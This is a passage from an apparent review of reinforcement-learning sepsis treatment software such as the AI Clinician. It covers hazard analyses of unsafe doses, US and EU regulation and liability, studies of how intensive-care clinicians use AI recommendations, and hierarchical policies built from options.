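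A doctor at the bedside could catch all of these mistakes, so developers stress that such software is only advisory. Habli and colleagues reply that doctors must then either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the software adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which weakens both their control and their understanding.

Doctors often check advice without redoing the work behind it. A doctor who consults a kidney specialist may ask why the specialist prefers one drug, notice that the answer overlooks an allergy, and decide against the drug within a minute or two. The specialist can give reasons and is accountable for them, whereas the AI Clinician gives two numbers that a doctor can only compare with a dose worked out independently. A good explanation could make a quick, partial check possible, although experiments suggest that clinicians' checks often fail.

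Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions, and that developers and safety engineers should share the accountability. This is reasonable, but sharing accountability doesn't give anyone more control over the dose, so they also ask what evidence of safety a hospital should have before it uses the software.

### The safety case for the AI Clinician

Engineers in dangerous industries often present such evidence as a safety case, a document in which developers argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Writing one forces them to spell out assumptions that other people can then challenge. Habli and colleagues think a safety case written once, before launch, is not enough for this kind of software. Doctors change how they work once they have the software, which can undermine the original assumptions, so developers need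 to keep revising the case with data from actual use.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the evidence that a safety case for the AI Clinician would need. The team included Habli and Komorowski, the AI Clinician's lead developer, so this was not an outside audit. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four situations in which a certain dose would be hazardous, then counted how often clinicians had given that dose in the Boston records.

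| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
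| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and doctors treating sepsis have traditionally aimed for at least 65 mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, gives a rough idea of how full the circulation is.

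Clinicians made one of these unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data (2.2%). The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did significantly better than the clinicians on three of the hazards, but there was no significant difference on giving too little fluid.

The team then retrained the policy, keeping the usual reward for survival and penalty for death but subtracting 30 points for every unsafe decision. They chose 30 by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because it now recommended treatment for some of the low blood pressure it had previously left untreated.

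That is still only about 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. A penalty makes the policy less likely to choose an unsafe dose but doesn't rule it out. The states may also contribute, because a policy that gives every patient in a cluster the same dose can undertreat the few whose blood pressure is very low. Each hazard depends on at most three measurements, so a few lines of ordinary code could block these doses after the policy chooses them.

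The comparison with clinicians also favors the software less than it appears to. Clinicians mostly left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated it on purpose. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. Others were probably dying, and the team had missed them when it tried to exclude patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment. A clinician who broke one of the four rules may have had a good reason that the records left out, and the software never has access to such reasons.

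Festor and colleagues also report that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. In off-policy evaluation, the original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. But survival earned 100 points and death minus 100, so 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that roughly half died. About a fifth of such patients actually die within 90 days. Scores this unrealistic can't show how much the retraining reduced performance.

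The team calls the analysis necessary but not sufficient, and names other hazards that a finished system would have to avoid, such as quickly giving a patient with heart failure a large amount of fluid. None of the four covers the sudden dose changes that worried Habli and colleagues. Still, the method found thousands of questionable recommendations by checking what the policy does, without explaining any of them.

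### Is proof better than explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that patients need evidence that a treatment works more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anybody knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how treatments work are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can still do harm. On this view, insisting on explanations could hurt patients if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand.

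The history of sepsis alerts gives this argument some support. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals adopted before an independent test found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor could have read a plausible explanation for each alert without learning how often the model missed sepsis or raised false alarms.

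The same review reports better results for another alert, TREWS, in a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But the study didn't randomise patients, so more attentive care could explain the difference, as in OVISS.

Treatment policies for sepsis have much weaker evidence than aspirin or lithium, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. The review accepts decision support at this stage but recommends stronger evidence before software acts unsupervised. If proof is what matters, a policy without a trial fails even if someone can explain it, so London's argument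 does not support the AI Clinician as it stands.

Explanations would still be useful after a successful trial. A drug trial usually tests one substance at a few doses, while a trial of a treatment policy tests hundreds of recommendations, and a good average result could hide some bad recommendations. Some of the AI Clinician's states might include only a handful of trial patients, and a doctor treating a new patient in one of those states would want to know how much evidence supported the recommended dose.

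### American device law

In the United States, software that recommends treatment can count as a medical device, in which case its developer generally has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it is safe and effective. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), sets out how the agency interprets the exemption.

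The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signal patterns, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, not a patient. It must let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

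For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. They should also describe how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in validation. The software should flag missing or unusual data for the patient.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. In the January guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This would hardly help a sepsis policy that recommends one of 25 dose combinations, because it would be hard to argue that only one is appropriate while doctors still disagree about fluids and vasopressors.

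Urgency is a bigger obstacle, because the FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the basis for a recommendation. Its 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. A policy that doses vasopressors in septic shock would very probably count as one too, and if it takes continuous readings from a bedside monitor, it may also fail the criterion about signals.

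For less urgent decisions, a short decision tree would do much to meet the review criterion, since a doctor can follow it from the patient's measurements to the recommendation. The developer would still have to describe the data and the validation. A feature ranking would not be enough, because it shows which inputs mattered but not how they led to the recommendation. Neither would help meet the criterion in an emergency. Once software counts as a device, the FDA mainly asks whether it is safe and effective, which neither a tree nor a ranking can establish.

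Under the exemption, a developer who makes a policy easy to review may no longer have to show the FDA that it works, even though a rule as clear as the one from OVISS can still be unproven. London would presumably prefer to require proof first and make explanation optional.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Software guiding sepsis treatment would almost certainly need one. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that such devices must meet the requirements of both the Act and medical device law.

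Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", include information that helps to explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation. A decision tree would make the output easy to interpret, but the hospital would still need the rest of the instructions. A feature ranking might help if it really explained the dose. The list of measurements that Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors didn't explain the dose, so it would be a poor candidate.

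Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. A tree would make it easier to see when a recommendation doesn't fit a patient, as would a ranking, though less reliably. Neither is enough by itself, because a doctor with the power to override a dose may still lack the time or training to judge it, the problem Habli and colleagues raised.

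Article 86 looks like the most useful provision for patients. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include systems used in emergency triage to assess how urgently patients need care, but not medical devices in general. So a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis policy would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the dose. In triage, the path through a decision tree could supply the main elements of a decision, while a ranking would supply only some of them. The hospital would also have to explain how much the staff had relied on the software.

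None of these rights or duties yet has much force in practice. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026.
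- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, instead of 2 August 2027.

A patient probably can't make much use of Article 86 before December 2027, even though its original date of 2 August 2026 has passed. The article is separate from the high-risk obligations, but it depends on the rules that class a system as high-risk. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, developers can also keep selling it without meeting the new obligations, unless they change its design significantly.

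The requirements for medical devices may shrink before they take effect. A new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows the European Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Lawmakers rejected a plan to move medical devices to the part of the Act where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. However, the Commission's separate plan to simplify device law, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would also amend the list of product laws that determines which part covers these devices.

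### The end of the American model card

The United States also has a transparency rule for patient-record software, but it is about to disappear. Hospitals generally buy record systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), because certain Medicare programmes require them. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems who supply a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, which patients it is meant for, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

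Neither a decision tree nor a feature ranking would satisfy this rule. The model card describes a tool as a whole and doesn't have to explain why the tool recommends a particular dose for a patient. It covers some of what a readable policy leaves out, such as where the data came from and whether anyone tested the policy at another hospital.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model card as part of wider cuts to its certification rules. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected that this would be a step backwards for accountability, and Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the change opposed it. ONC went ahead in October 2026. The final rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the published information up to date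 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts the point about clinicians but says that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. This is persuasive for a treatment policy, because an intensive-care doctor has no time to study a validation report while treating patients, but someone at the hospital should read it before the software is switched on. From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it in their contracts.

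The remaining discrimination rule is narrower. Hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision tool uses inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The AI Clinician, for example, uses age. A decision tree would show every input the policy uses, and so would a ranking that listed all of them, not just the top five. Neither would show whether the policy treats one group worse through other measurements, so the hospital would have to compare the policy's recommendations across groups.

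### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

None of these rules settles who compensates an injured patient. In an American malpractice case, the court mainly asks whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) therefore conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that doctors are safest legally if they follow standard care and use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. That use of AI would remove most of the benefit of a treatment policy, which can improve care only by changing what doctors do.

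Jurors may be less strict than this suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted it more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. Participants read short scenarios, though, while a real jury would hear days of argument and expert evidence.

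The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to sue the developer of an AI system. It treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. An opaque policy could therefore become a legal risk for its developer, even though the directive doesn't require a decision tree, a ranking or any other explanation.

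An explanation could help or hurt a doctor's defense. If the screen shows only a dose, a doctor who follows it can claim not to have known that the evidence for it was weak. But if the screen also shows that only three similar patients ever received that dose, the doctor knew, or should have known, how little evidence there was.

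## What do clinicians want to know about a treatment recommendation?

A warning that only three similar patients received a given dose is useless unless the doctor reads it and can act on it. Researchers have asked clinicians what they want treatment recommendation software to show, and have watched them use it on realistic cases. Watching is the better guide to what the software should show, because people often ask for information they then ignore.

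### Twenty-four clinicians, four patients

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients in a newer version of the Boston database. They tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior doctors on a unit), six were advanced practice providers (who also make treatment decisions), and three were fellows (doctors training in the specialty). The researchers called the software "Sepsis-AI" in case any of the clinicians knew of the dispute over the original.

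Each participant worked through four real cases on a video call, thinking aloud. The screen showed the patient's history, measurements and treatments so far, with trends over time and abnormal values in red. Participants then chose whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor. They had no advice on the first case, and on the other three they saw the software's recommendation in three forms, always in this order:

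- **Text only:** the recommended doses.
- **Feature explanation:** the doses, plus the five measurements that did most to place the patient in a particular state.
- **Alternative treatments:** the doses, plus five treatments ranked by Q-value and coloured by how often doctors had given each one to similar patients.

The researchers picked moments when the software disagreed with the most common choice in the records. One patient was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator whose blood pressure was low. The software recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid, while most of the attending physicians who saw her case without advice chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor.

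Participants rated the feature explanation 0.83 points more useful than text alone on a seven-point scale. But their choices matched the advice about 42% of the time regardless of its form, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen it. They rated cases about a point more difficult when they saw the alternatives than when they saw no advice. Practice could account for some of these differences, since everyone saw the three forms in the same order.

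The think-aloud recordings suggest that the extra difficulty arose partly because some doctors looked for the reason for a dose in the feature chart, which explained only how the software had grouped the patient. One doctor had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, found blood urea on the chart instead, and spent time guessing at the connection. Another couldn't see why low urea would favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

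### Ignoring, relying, considering and negotiating

Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants by how they used the advice. Seven ignored it in all 21 of their decisions. They were usually sure of their plan before they saw the recommendation, and in three of those decisions they didn't mention it. One admitted thinking longer than usual about a vasopressor before giving fluid anyway.

Two participants relied on the software, accepting at least part of its advice every time. One of them took a higher score to mean that past patients had done better on that treatment. The score was a Q-value, which is only a model's estimate, and nothing on the chart would have corrected the mistake.

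Three clinicians either adopted or dismissed each recommendation as a whole. They adopted the recommendation in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they felt unsure.

The largest group, twelve participants, negotiated. The advice had no influence on half of their 36 decisions, but in the others they often accepted some parts and changed or postponed the rest. One doctor didn't object to a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Another, who already agreed with the general plan, was happy to let the software set the amount of fluid. A third wanted to restart vasopressors, saw on the alternatives chart that few doctors had done so, and gave fluid instead. Negotiators were more willing to defer to the advice when the patient looked stable.

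Seniority doesn't seem to explain these patterns. Both participants who relied on the software were attending physicians, as were five of the seven who ignored it.

Sivaraman and colleagues think negotiation comes closest to appropriate reliance when nobody knows the right answer. But it creates a problem for the policy, because each of the AI Clinician's Q-values is for a pair of doses. A doctor who accepts the fluid and refuses the vasopressor has in effect chosen another of the 25 pairs. The software could show that pair's Q-value next to the recommended pair's. The difference might be small, because the team noticed that the AI Clinician often scored several treatments about the same. The software could not show a Q-value for a two-hour delay, because the AI Clinician works in four-hour blocks.

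Many of the participants' complaints were about the policy itself. Eleven of the 24 wanted bedside information that the software didn't have, such as an ultrasound scan or a leg-raise test, in which doctors lift the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Participants also found the software's fluid doses odd. The middle of its five dose levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally check the response after one or two.

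### Eight kinds of cue

Several of the same researchers later broke advice down into smaller pieces. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues define a reasoning cue as a single piece of information from an AI system that can influence a decision, whether or not it recommends anything. They followed six critical-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, then asked 25 fellows to plan treatment for four complex sepsis patients, three with cues and one without. The software produced eight kinds of cue from the 100 most similar patients in the Boston records.

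| Cue | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | Up to three measurements the patient shares with similar patients | No visible influence |
| Unusual features | A history of heart valve disease in a woman with low blood pressure | Four of five fellows looked for more evidence and decided she could tolerate more fluid |
| Risk score | A patient "as likely as not" to need a vasopressor | One fellow proposed a small test dose of fluid |
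| Difference in risk between plans | Better predicted survival with diuretics | One fellow chose diuretics |
| How common a plan was | Almost no doctors had stopped fluid and given diuretics | One fellow looked for another way to limit fluid |
| Consensus | Most doctors gave no vasopressor to patients like a woman in her 80s | Fellows weighing a vasopressor against fluid gave fluid |
| Mention of a plan | Diuretics listed as an option for a man in his 70s | 12 of 19 fellows considered them, against 1 of 6 without AI |
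| Recommended plan | Withdraw the same man's second vasopressor | All six who saw a direct recommendation agreed, as did most fellows without it |

Merely mentioning diuretics had a large effect. Nine of the twelve fellows who considered them gave them, and one said the idea would probably not have come up unless the patient's breathing had got worse. Fellows were also quick to doubt a plan that few other doctors had chosen. In the 2023 study, by contrast, three participants worried that showing colleagues' choices would steer novices towards common mistakes.

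The unusual feature had a less predictable effect. A history of valve disease is a reason to be careful with fluid, but the patient's latest heart scan showed no current disease. After the fellows noticed and resolved this conflict, they felt able to give more fluid. None of the six who saw her case without AI gave more than a litre, the amount her real doctors had given.

Even advice that fellows rejected could be useful. One fellow disagreed with a suggestion to give a patient neither fluid nor vasopressors and, while working out why, thought of a kidney complication of liver failure that called for a vasopressor. Another was surprised that stopping both treatments had the best predicted outcome, guessed that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if the patient improved.

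Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of these decisions were better, and only five or six fellows saw each combination of screen and patient. Measuring this matters because a cue can change a plan without supporting the new one. For the woman in her 80s, the consensus cue gave the fellows a reason to avoid vasopressors, but no reason to prefer fluid to diuretics. Fluid might have worsened her breathing until she needed a ventilator, and her real doctors gave diuretics, though they may have been wrong.

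### Routine steps and open questions

Clinicians in both parts of the 2026 study distinguished between steps largely set by protocol and steps that depend on judgment. When they first suspect sepsis, they quickly start antibiotics, fluid and, if necessary, vasopressors, because they believe delay does more harm than overtreatment. Software that recommends the same treatment adds little at this point, though some clinicians liked the reassurance. If it recommends something else, they would have to depart from guidelines and hospital rules to follow an unproven policy.

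The same conflict appeared in 2023, when eight participants said they expected the software to follow the guidelines. One doctor quickly stopped trusting it when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. Another insisted on trying fluid first, although the evidence for that order is weak, as the current guidelines state. A policy might therefore be right to differ from usual practice, but its developers would need a trial to show it.

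Clinicians were more interested in help with decisions that the guidelines leave open, such as how much more fluid to give after the first few litres and how to withdraw treatment as the patient recovers. Teams on rounds often removed one treatment at a time to make sure the patient stayed stable. A fellow said that giving diuretics to a patient still on a vasopressor always felt a little bold, and that the software's survival estimate had helped. A doctor on a specialised unit called such decisions an "evidence-free zone".

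Limiting advice to the open questions is hard. The researchers chose the four patients for their complexity, but many fellows saw them as straightforward, and people who see only one sensible plan don't look for help choosing. Fellows also wanted to form their own impression first and then see the unusual features, especially if the patient wasn't improving.

For the difficult cases, the fellows most wanted what one of them called "true data", meaning concrete figures about identifiable groups of patients. This is a reasonable request, but some of these figures can mislead, which the fellows didn't mention. Records can show directly what doctors gave to 100 similar patients, but a difference in survival between those who got diuretics and those who didn't is open to confounding, since doctors tend to give diuretics later in the illness, when patients may already be recovering. Q-values have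 the same flaw, but a doctor may believe the survival figure more readily.

### What clinicians say they need

Interviews and surveys cover more people and hospitals, but they record opinions, often about software that the respondents have never used. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 22 of whom had used AI at work. Three quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a general ward, but only 44% would trust it for a critically ill patient in intensive care, the kind of patient a sepsis policy is meant for. The 2023 negotiators similarly gave way more easily when the patient looked stable.

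Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that suggested a different type of fluid. Ten preferred opting in to the change over opting out, and seven wanted a link to the evidence. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to be sure which difference the clinicians were responding to.

Developers and clinicians may also disagree about what needs explaining. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output in their own work, and they learned how a system behaved by experimenting with it. They also reported having little legal or organisational support when the software was uncertain or wrong. Being told that the rebuilt AI Clinician's policy scored 83.8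 out of 100 would mean little to them, but they could use a warning that its data leave out fluid given before the patient reached intensive care.

*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez) combined six interviews with a questionnaire answered by 41 health professionals. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether to trust a system, but still consistently asked for explanations. Several of the 2023 participants likewise said they would judge the software by its published evidence before using it. Some wanted a randomised trial, while one doctor would have been satisfied with software that matched their own decisions 95% of the time, although such software might save work but could hardly improve treatment.

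Uncertainty matters to clinicians outside intensive care too. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out software that suggests one of four therapy programmes for a patient. The psychologists valued charts showing how uncertain each prediction was and lists of the answers that counted for and against it. They were willing to trust the software for screening before an interview, as long as it flagged any risk of suicide, and they wanted ongoing data on its performance.

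Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal explanations of a diagnosis, which describe how one thing leads to another. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

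For a treatment policy, counterfactual explanations are easier to justify than causal ones. Developers can change the blood pressure entered for a patient, rerun the policy and report whether the recommended dose changes. This shows how the policy behaves, but not how the patient would respond to another dose. A causal explanation would have to cover that response, and a policy learned from past records often can't support such an explanation.

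Clinicians and patients also want some limits on openness about AI. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes workshops at a European university hospital with health professionals, software developers, patients and others. Of the 29 people who answered a first questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. The participants still rejected a proposal to note in the prescription or care plan that AI had been used. Without such a record, it would be harder to establish after an injury whether the doctor had followed the software.

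### What an explanation should contain

Together, these studies support seven items. The evidence for some comes from clinicians' observed decisions in simulated cases, and for others only from what clinicians said they wanted.

| Item | Observed behaviour or stated preference? |
|---|---|
| The main alternatives and how close their scores were | Observed: a doctor switched from vasopressors to fluid after seeing the ranked alternatives |
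| The expected course under each plan | Observed for predicted mortality; stated for outcomes such as coming off vasopressors |
| How many similar patients there were and what doctors gave them | Observed: fellows reconsidered plans that few doctors had chosen |
| Anything unusual about this patient | Observed: fellows checked the heart again before giving more fluid |
| Evidence that following the policy helps patients | Stated |
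| How uncertain the recommendation is | Mostly stated; a middling risk score also prompted a test dose of fluid |
| When not to use the system | Stated: clinicians named patients and bedside findings that the software could not take into account |

An item that has been observed to influence clinicians' decisions does not necessarily improve them. The three items supported mostly or entirely by what clinicians say they want are also the ones most likely to stop a doctor from following bad advice. It would be a mistake to leave them out just because nobody has yet observed clinicians using them.

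Presenting the patient's expected course needs particular care. One fellow thought survival was the only outcome that mattered for such sick patients, while another thought mainly about how to get them off vasopressors. A screen could show both outcomes, but it should indicate whether the figures come from a trial or from past patients whose doctors chose their treatment.

The evidence of benefit and the list of unsuitable patients rarely change, so a hospital can teach clinicians both before they use the software, rather than show them on the screen at the bedside. Clinicians say they would read such background, though American regulators report that they rarely opened the model cards. The software could also apply some of the limits itself. In the 2026 study, it gave no prediction for a plan that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. One fellow complained that a promising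 screen "never really provided an answer", but an answer based on so few patients would have been little better than a guess.

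## How does a hierarchical policy work, and is it easier to follow?

Half of the clinicians in the 2023 study negotiated over the software's advice, but a policy that outputs a single pair of doses leaves them little to negotiate. In a hierarchical policy, the upper level might decide to support the circulation, the next level might choose a vasopressor, and the lowest might set the dose. A doctor who could see all three choices might reject one and keep the others.

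### Options

Much of the work on hierarchical reinforcement learning builds on a framework from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an option as a course of action that can last for several steps. It has three parts:

- a set of states in which it may start
- its own policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

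An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. An option for septic shock might start when blood pressure is low, give fluid in repeated doses, and stop when the pressure recovers or fluid collects in the lungs.

The upper policy chooses an option and, when that option ends, chooses another. A single dose also counts as a one-step option, so the upper policy can choose between long plans and single actions.

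The value of an option $o$ in state $s$ is an extension of the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^{k}\,Q(s',o')\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option lasts, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards along the way, $s'$ is the state in which it stops, and $o'$ is the option the upper policy chooses next. An option is worth the rewards collected while it runs plus the discounted value of what follows.

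Suppose the fluid option has a 70% chance of restoring the patient's blood pressure after two steps, which leaves the patient in a state worth 0.9. It has a 30% chance of stopping after one step because fluid builds up in the lungs, which leaves the patient in a state worth 0.5. With no rewards along the way and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the option is worth 0.7 × 0.99² × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.77. A doctor can question the parts of this calculation, such as the 70% chance, which may be far too optimistic for a patient with a weak heart.

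Committing to a plan for hours would worry the clinicians who wanted to check a patient's response after one or two. Sutton and colleagues let the computer reconsider at each step. It compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They prove that a policy with this rule does at least as well as one that always waits for the option to stop.

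Options also make the current plan part of the explanation. Two patients with identical measurements might get different treatment, one receiving fluid under a plan to restore blood pressure and the other a diuretic under a plan to remove excess fluid. A doctor who saw only the measurements and the doses would not understand why the treatments differed.

Under this framework, a policy can only be as good as its options allow. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to find its way through four connected rooms, using options that each lead to a doorway. When the goal was in a doorway, the program found the best route from everywhere after two rounds of calculation, because it could plan room by room instead of one small move at a time. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task. Similarly, a policy can never recommend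 a treatment that the developers left out of every option.

### A sepsis system with three levels

The AI Clinician chose only fluid and vasopressor doses, but patients with sepsis often need treatment for several organs at once. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchical system that covers six treatments. The system consists of agents, parts of the program that each have their own policy.

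| Level | Decision | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Root agent | What to treat | Nothing, the nervous system, the circulation, the kidneys, or a mixture |
| Organ agents | Which treatment | Anaesthetic, painkiller or both; fluid, vasopressor or both; a diuretic or dialysis |
| Dose agents | How much | One of four dose levels for each drug |

The kidney agent is an exception because it chooses the diuretic dose or dialysis directly. A physician selected the organs and treatments, and the team ruled out giving diuretics and dialysis together because doctors rarely do so.

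A flat policy would have to choose every treatment in one step. The anaesthetic, painkiller, fluid and vasopressor each have five levels, including none. Kidney treatment has six options: no treatment, four diuretic doses, or dialysis. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 3,750 combinations, while the root agent has only five choices.

But the five branches differ greatly in size. Treating nothing is one combination. Treating only the nervous system covers 24 (5 × 5, minus the one with neither drug), treating only the circulation covers another 24, and treating only the kidneys covers five. These add up to 54, so the other 3,696 combinations fall under "mixture". Patients in septic shock who are on a ventilator usually need both sedation and a vasopressor, which puts them in this branch, so a doctor learns almost nothing from the root's choice for them.

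Within the mixture branch, three more agents choose the treatments for the three organ systems. Each one receives the doses proposed for the other two, so the circulation agent, for example, can take sedation into account. A mathematical constraint ensures that the combined value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its best treatment without searching through every combination of treatments.

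The dose levels are as coarse as the AI Clinician's. The top vasopressor level starts at 44.42 micrograms per kilogram over four hours, or about 0.19 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The OVISS rule typically started vasopressin at a much lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did, but this system would put both doses in the same level.

### How value passes up the hierarchy

The lower agents learn Q-values from the records in the usual way. The root then gives each organ system the value of the best treatment available below it:

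$$Q_{\text{root}}(s,\text{organ})\;\leftarrow\;\max_{a}\,Q_{\text{organ}}(s,a)$$

If the best treatment for the circulation has a value of 12 and the best for the kidneys has a value of 9, the root chooses the circulation. The arrow means that training moves the root's value towards the value on the right in small steps.

The published formula for choosing no treatment oddly uses only the immediate reward, while the values of the other four choices include rewards from the rest of the patient's stay. For a patient so ill that every treatment has a strongly negative value, no treatment could have the highest value. The formula may be shorthand for a more sensible calculation in the program, but a reviewer should check, especially since Gottesman and colleagues found other policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients.

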